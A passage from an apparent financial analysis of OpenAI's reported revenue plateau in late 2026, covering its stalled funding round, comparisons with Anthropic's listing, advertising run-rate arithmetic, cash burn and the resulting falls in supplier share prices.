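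The argument is incomplete because the total doesn't show how much computing supports partner sales. Anthropic also needs computing to train its models and to serve customers who buy directly. If Amazon uses its own spare capacity to answer a customer's request, Amazon carries the risk for that sale. The terms on price and responsibility for the service, which are in Anthropic's contracts with each cloud company, matter at least as much.

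The SEC's staff reviewed the prospectus before the listing. In comment letters, they can question a company's choice between reporting gross and net revenue, and the company has to answer in writing. Completing a review does not mean that the staff endorsed the accounting. The SEC publishes these letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic is about the middle of December 2026. Any exchange over gross reporting should become public then.

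If this correspondence shows that the staff questioned Anthropic about its cloud sales and accepted its answer, OpenAI would know which contract terms support gross reporting. It could then seek similar terms for its newer sales through Amazon and Google before its own listing.

### The unfilled $20 billion

OpenAI did not finish its funding round before Anthropic's shares began trading. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit the rest. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one financial adviser had found no wealthy clients who were interested. The adviser also described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

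*OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) attributes the cuts in both the target and the price to limited investor interest. The Financial Times attributed the continuing trouble more specifically to OpenAI's valuation, its need for cash and the price of Anthropic's shares, and did not list the revenue correction as a reason.

OpenAI's losses support the concern about cash. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying employees in shares. Anthropic's was $567 million. Landymore points out that OpenAI lost more in those three months than Anthropic had lost from operations in its entire history.

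| | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $1.84 |
| OpenAI, third quarter | About $10 billion | $13.5 billion | About $1.35 |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $0.57 billion | $0.03 |

OpenAI's loss grew more slowly than its revenue, which is what a company on its way to profit should show, provided that both quarterly figures treat share-based pay the same way. But the comparison with Anthropic is harsh. Anthropic had even made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, before it spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third. (Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but Oreskovic explains that most of this came from the accounting treatment of its convertible notes, a type of debt that can turn into shares.)

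The argument about Anthropic's share price is weaker. According to the Financial Times, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, below the $2 trillion investors had first expected, made it harder for OpenAI to defend a similar price. But by 4 December, Forlini reports, Anthropic's shares had risen 45% above the offer price, valuing the company at nearly $2.2 trillion. A more convincing argument is that investors who wanted a stake in an AI lab could now buy shares in one with higher revenue than OpenAI, far smaller losses and audited accounts, and could sell those shares whenever they liked.

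OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to do so at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment toward AI improved. Investors who expect that also have a reason to wait rather than buy at $1.25 trillion now.

The missing $9 billion doesn't threaten OpenAI immediately. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. The round matters more as a test of OpenAI's valuation, because a private valuation that investors won't support is a poor basis for pricing a public listing.

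OpenAI responded to the Financial Times by citing its third-quarter growth and nearly 100 million paying customers. It has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027.

The forecast for 2026 fits the corrected revenue figure well. OpenAI took in roughly $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, which leaves $12.6 billion of the forecast for the fourth. That is about what OpenAI would take in over three months if its annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion. A steady rise from $50 billion to the $70 billion that OpenAI had forecast for December would bring in about $15 billion. The full-year forecast therefore left little room for the growth that OpenAI was asking investors to pay for, though it may have been cautious or out of date.

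## The December report that revenue had stopped growing

On 3 December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stopped growing. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter (Prior, 2026, *OpenAI's $50B Revenue Plateau Sparks Selloff Across Nvidia*).

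Annualized revenue had grown about 21% a month in the third quarter, a pace that would have taken it to $73 billion by November. Instead, it went from "almost $50 billion" in September to "about $50 billion" in November. Rounding could hide a little growth, but even a rise from $49 billion to $51 billion would be only 2% a month.

Prior, Forlini and Landymore all repeat the Journal's figure, so their articles don't confirm it independently. OpenAI did not deny the figure in its public replies, but it had not disputed the mistaken $70 billion figure in September either. OpenAI's own revenue forecast for 2026 is better support, because it is consistent with annualized revenue not growing in the fourth quarter.

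The stall would not show up in quarterly accounts right away. At a steady $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, about 25% more than in the third, because annualized revenue was much lower when the third quarter began. If annualized revenue stayed at that level, recognized revenue would not stop growing until the first quarter of 2027.

The stall may also look worse than it was if the usage projection that Landymore describes extends the recent trend. September's $50 billion would then have included some projected growth and November's very little, so monthly sales could have risen during the autumn while the annualized figure stayed level. If OpenAI still multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, as it did early in the year, sales were flat.

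### The missed target

If $50 billion was nearly 20% below target, the target was about $62 billion. In October, OpenAI had told investors to expect at least $70 billion by the end of the year. The two numbers are consistent if $62 billion was the target for the end of November. The table shows the steady growth of about 12% a month that would have taken OpenAI from $50 billion to $70 billion.

| End of month | On the way to $70 billion | Reported |
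|---|---|---|
| September | $50 billion | Almost $50 billion |
| October | $56 billion | No figure |
| November | $63 billion | About $50 billion |
| December | $70 billion | Not yet known |

Prior describes the target as covering sales for the whole December quarter, which gives a similar result. The path in the table would produce about $15 billion of revenue for the quarter, and $12.5 billion is 17% less.

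The $62 billion could also have been the internal target for the end of December. OpenAI would then have promised investors at least $8 billion more than it was planning for. Companies usually give outsiders the easier target, so the November reading is more likely.

OpenAI would need to grow 40% in December alone to reach $70 billion on time, about twice the growth its executives reported for July. The miss also hurts the company's credibility, because OpenAI fell far behind the target within eight weeks. The headline of Rao (2026), *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, presents the $70 billion as an effort to calm investors, one day after they learned that the September figure was wrong.

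### The reported reasons

The Journal's sources blamed the stall largely on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Forlini found public complaints from several early testers. One was very impressed by the model's ability to operate a computer but "genuinely hated" other parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

The opinions of a few testers are weak evidence about a company with nearly 100 million paying customers, and programmers who review models in public are unlike most ChatGPT subscribers. But the explanation is consistent with OpenAI's account of the summer, when Friar and Taylor credited faster growth partly to the GPT-5.6 models. If a good model can raise annualized revenue by 20% in a month, growth could plausibly stop after a poor one.

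The sources also said that customers had not increased their spending, which Prior applies to both consumers and businesses. This describes the stall more than it explains it, because revenue is the number of customers multiplied by what each one spends. It also suggests that OpenAI wasn't gaining many customers, since more customers spending the same amount would have raised revenue.

Competition is the third reason, and the timing matters for each rival. Forlini names three:

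- **Anthropic** has won many business customers, and it was doing so throughout the period. It is the most believable cause of the three.
- **Google** released its Neon model in late November. Forlini cites data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models, as evidence that Neon is taking market share. But Neon came too late to explain October, and OpenRouter's users are unusually free to switch.
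- **Amazon** released its open model Ergo in the first days of December, so it can't have affected revenue in October or November at all.

Neon and Ergo matter more for whether growth returns. OpenAI will have to win back customers from stronger rivals than it faced when growth stopped.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesman told the Journal that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that the company was finding significant new business in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's cybersecurity products belong to a program called Daybreak, but the reports don't give its revenue. The company told Forlini that it was becoming more diversified and that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

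The enterprise figure doesn't rebut the Journal's report, because it covers the third quarter, which ended on 30 September, before the stall. Investors had already seen growth of 107% for that business in October. A figure for October or November would have been a much better reply, and OpenAI had strong reason to give one if it was favourable.

On the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo, first reported by Bloomberg. It made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main goal and said the number of ChatGPT users was no longer the measure that mattered, according to *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026). The term presumably means that a dollar earned soon counts for more than one earned later. Brockman also told staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years, and warned that paying customers would sometimes get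 new capabilities first.

The memo doesn't prove that the stall caused the change, since a company preparing to list its shares has other reasons to concentrate on revenue. But Brockman would have known the November figures when he wrote it. The new goal gives less weight to the number of users, which fits awkwardly with the emphasis on advertising, since advertising depends on free users. Neely puts ChatGPT's audience at about 1.2 billion people a week, most of them on the free tier, and reports that Brockman intends to keep the free and cheap tiers.

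### The $3 billion advertising figure

Advertising reached $1 billion of annualized revenue by 31 August, less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). At an industry event in early December, Friar said that the annualized figure had been $2 billion before the holiday period and had risen to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a heavy online shopping day that fell on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether that pace would last.

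The jump makes sense if OpenAI extrapolated from Cyber Monday alone. Dividing $3 billion by 365 gives $8.2 million of advertising sales for that day, compared with about $5.5 million a day at the earlier rate. An extra $2.7 million in one day would therefore have added $1 billion to the annualized figure.

A longer period would have almost removed the effect. The table assumes that every day except Cyber Monday brought in $5.5 million.

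| Period ending on Cyber Monday | Advertising revenue | Annualized |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $8.2 million | $3.0 billion |
| One week | $41 million | $2.1 billion |
| Four weeks | $156 million | $2.0 billion |

OpenAI would have had to sell about $82 million of advertising on Cyber Monday, 15 times the normal amount, for that one day to bring the result of the four-week method to $3 billion. A strong holiday week could also have contributed, but a very short measurement period is the simplest explanation.

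Advertisers pay more on Cyber Monday because people are shopping, and they won't pay that much every day. If sales on every other day of the year stayed at the earlier rate, OpenAI would sell about $2 billion of advertising over twelve months, and Cyber Monday would contribute an extra $2.7 million.

Advertising is also too small to explain away the stall. At $2 billion, it is about 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, or less than $2 a year for each weekly user. It has plenty of room to grow, but it would have to reach about $14 billion to make up the missing $12 billion by itself. If advertising grew during October and November while total revenue stayed exactly level, all other revenue must have fallen slightly.

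Cyber Monday fell on the last day of November, so a companywide figure based on that day alone would include the advertising spike. Removing the spike would lower the figure from $50 billion to $49 billion. The Journal's figure is therefore much less sensitive to the holiday than Friar's, unless subscriptions or business usage also jumped that day.

### How long OpenAI's money would last

The Information reported in the same week that OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, a larger shortfall than it had previously forecast, Forlini writes. With revenue of about $35 billion for the year, OpenAI is spending well over two dollars for each dollar it earns.

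The missed target explains only a small part of the $45 billion outflow. With flat revenue, OpenAI takes in about $2.5 billion less in the fourth quarter than it would have on the path to $70 billion, and it saves some computing costs by serving fewer requests.

Forlini's source said OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, but did not say how much of it was cash. If OpenAI could spend all of it, the money would last almost three years at the 2026 burn rate. With a continuing shortfall of $12 billion a year and no cost savings, it would last a little over two years.

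Those estimates are probably generous because OpenAI plans to spend much more on computing. It expects total losses of about $280 billion by 2030, more than twice the balance Forlini reports. The company can survive a few poor quarters, but it can't carry out its plans without new investors or much more revenue. Forlini suggests slowing growth may be one reason OpenAI was struggling to fill its reduced $20 billion funding round.

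### The share falls of 4 December

Shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell overnight after the Journal's report, and some fell further on Friday. Prior gives the overnight changes, while Forlini's figures are from about 3 p.m. in New York, an hour before the market closed.

| Company | Overnight | Friday afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −6% | −12% |
| Nvidia | −3.7% to −5.6% | −8% |
| AMD and Broadcom | −3.7% to −5.6% | No figure |
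| Oracle | −4.1% | No figure |
| Microsoft and Amazon | About −1.6% | No figure |
| Anthropic | −4.5% | Roughly flat |

Jensen Huang had testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on Thursday, and Forlini attributes part of the fall in technology shares to the turmoil around Nvidia. A comparison with October supports this. CoreWeave fell almost three times as far as Nvidia on 8 October, but only one and a half times as far on 4 December. At the October ratio, CoreWeave's 12% fall in December would have gone with a fall of a little over 4% in Nvidia. So perhaps half of Nvidia's loss was unrelated to OpenAI, though two days of data are too few for a precise estimate.

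Microsoft's fall was small even though it earned $24.1 billion from arrangements related to OpenAI in its 2026 fiscal year, which ran from July 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI booked $21.2 billion of revenue in the same twelve months. Some of the $24.1 billion may not have come from OpenAI's own payments, but the comparison illustrates how much OpenAI's suppliers depend on money from its investors as well as its customers. Microsoft is large enough to absorb the loss of that business, unlike CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily to serve OpenAI.

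AMD is exposed differently, through a multi-year agreement to supply chips to OpenAI that AMD has said could bring in tens of billions of dollars. Much of that money depends on future orders, which OpenAI may delay or reduce if it misses its sales targets.

### OpenAI's own problem or weaker demand for AI

Puru Saxena, who founded the stock research firm AlphaTarget, argued that OpenAI might simply be losing market share and that investors were wrong to sell AI shares in general. Prior also reports the opposing view of unnamed analysts, who saw real weakness in demand that would last beyond one quarter. Both views could be right, because demand for OpenAI's products can weaken while demand for AI grows.

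Anthropic's share price supports Saxena's explanation. By Friday afternoon, the shares had recovered from their overnight fall and were 45% above the offer price. Investors who expected businesses to spend less on AI would have had little reason to pay so much for a company that depends on business customers. However, Anthropic and its shareholders had sold only about 5% of the company in the offering, so a fairly small group of buyers could have kept the price high. Investors' expectations may also be wrong.

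Sales are better evidence, but in the second quarter OpenAI's sales alone were a poor guide to demand for AI. Its revenue grew 18% while Anthropic's more than doubled. OpenAI then recovered within weeks of releasing new models, so a slow period need not be permanent.

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, and OpenAI's leaked growth rate for the same period was 50%. But those figures only run through the end of September, when OpenAI's stall began. Nobody has published Anthropic's sales for October and November, so they may have slowed as well.

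OpenAI also had internal problems that its rivals did not share. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left in August after less than eight months, according to 龙 in *业绩暴雷后紧急“灭火”，OpenAI CFO全员会表态*. Fidji Simo, who ran its product business, had resigned in July for health reasons, and another senior executive, Brad Lightcap, was leaving after eight years. Brockman said such departures were not very unusual. Annualized revenue from business customers more than doubled during the quarter in which Dresser left, so her departure can't have done much immediate damage. But large business contracts take months to negotiate, so any effect on them would appear later.

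Falling prices could make both explanations partly true. 龙 lists cheap open models among the pressures on OpenAI. If a business uses 50% more tokens but pays a third less for each, its bill stays the same. Chipmakers might do well in that case, but the labs would struggle to increase revenue, and Anthropic would eventually come under the same pressure.

The available evidence suggests that the stall is mainly a problem with OpenAI. The complaints concern its model, its chief rival was still growing fast when last reported, and the same thing had happened in the spring. That does little to help CoreWeave and Oracle, but Nvidia can sell chips to whichever companies win OpenAI's customers.

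### A different problem from October's

In October, investors learned that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion instead of $68 billion, but no one disputed that it had grown about 77% in a quarter. In December, a report said that annualized revenue was still $50 billion and had stopped growing.

For a company valued mostly on future sales, the second change is much more serious. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion, which was about 18 times annualized revenue before the October correction and 25 times after it. At the same price, that multiple would fall to 6.5 after a year if revenue grew 40% a quarter, as OpenAI had forecast for the end of 2026, but would stay at 25 if revenue didn't grow.

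The way OpenAI counts revenue could still partly explain the December report. If customers moved their purchases to Amazon's and Google's clouds during the autumn, OpenAI's annualized revenue, which leaves those sales out, could have stayed flat while spending on its models rose. But no report describes such a shift, and OpenAI did not mention one when it had the chance to defend its growth. A shift also would not explain why the company missed its own target, unless whoever set the target had not expected it.
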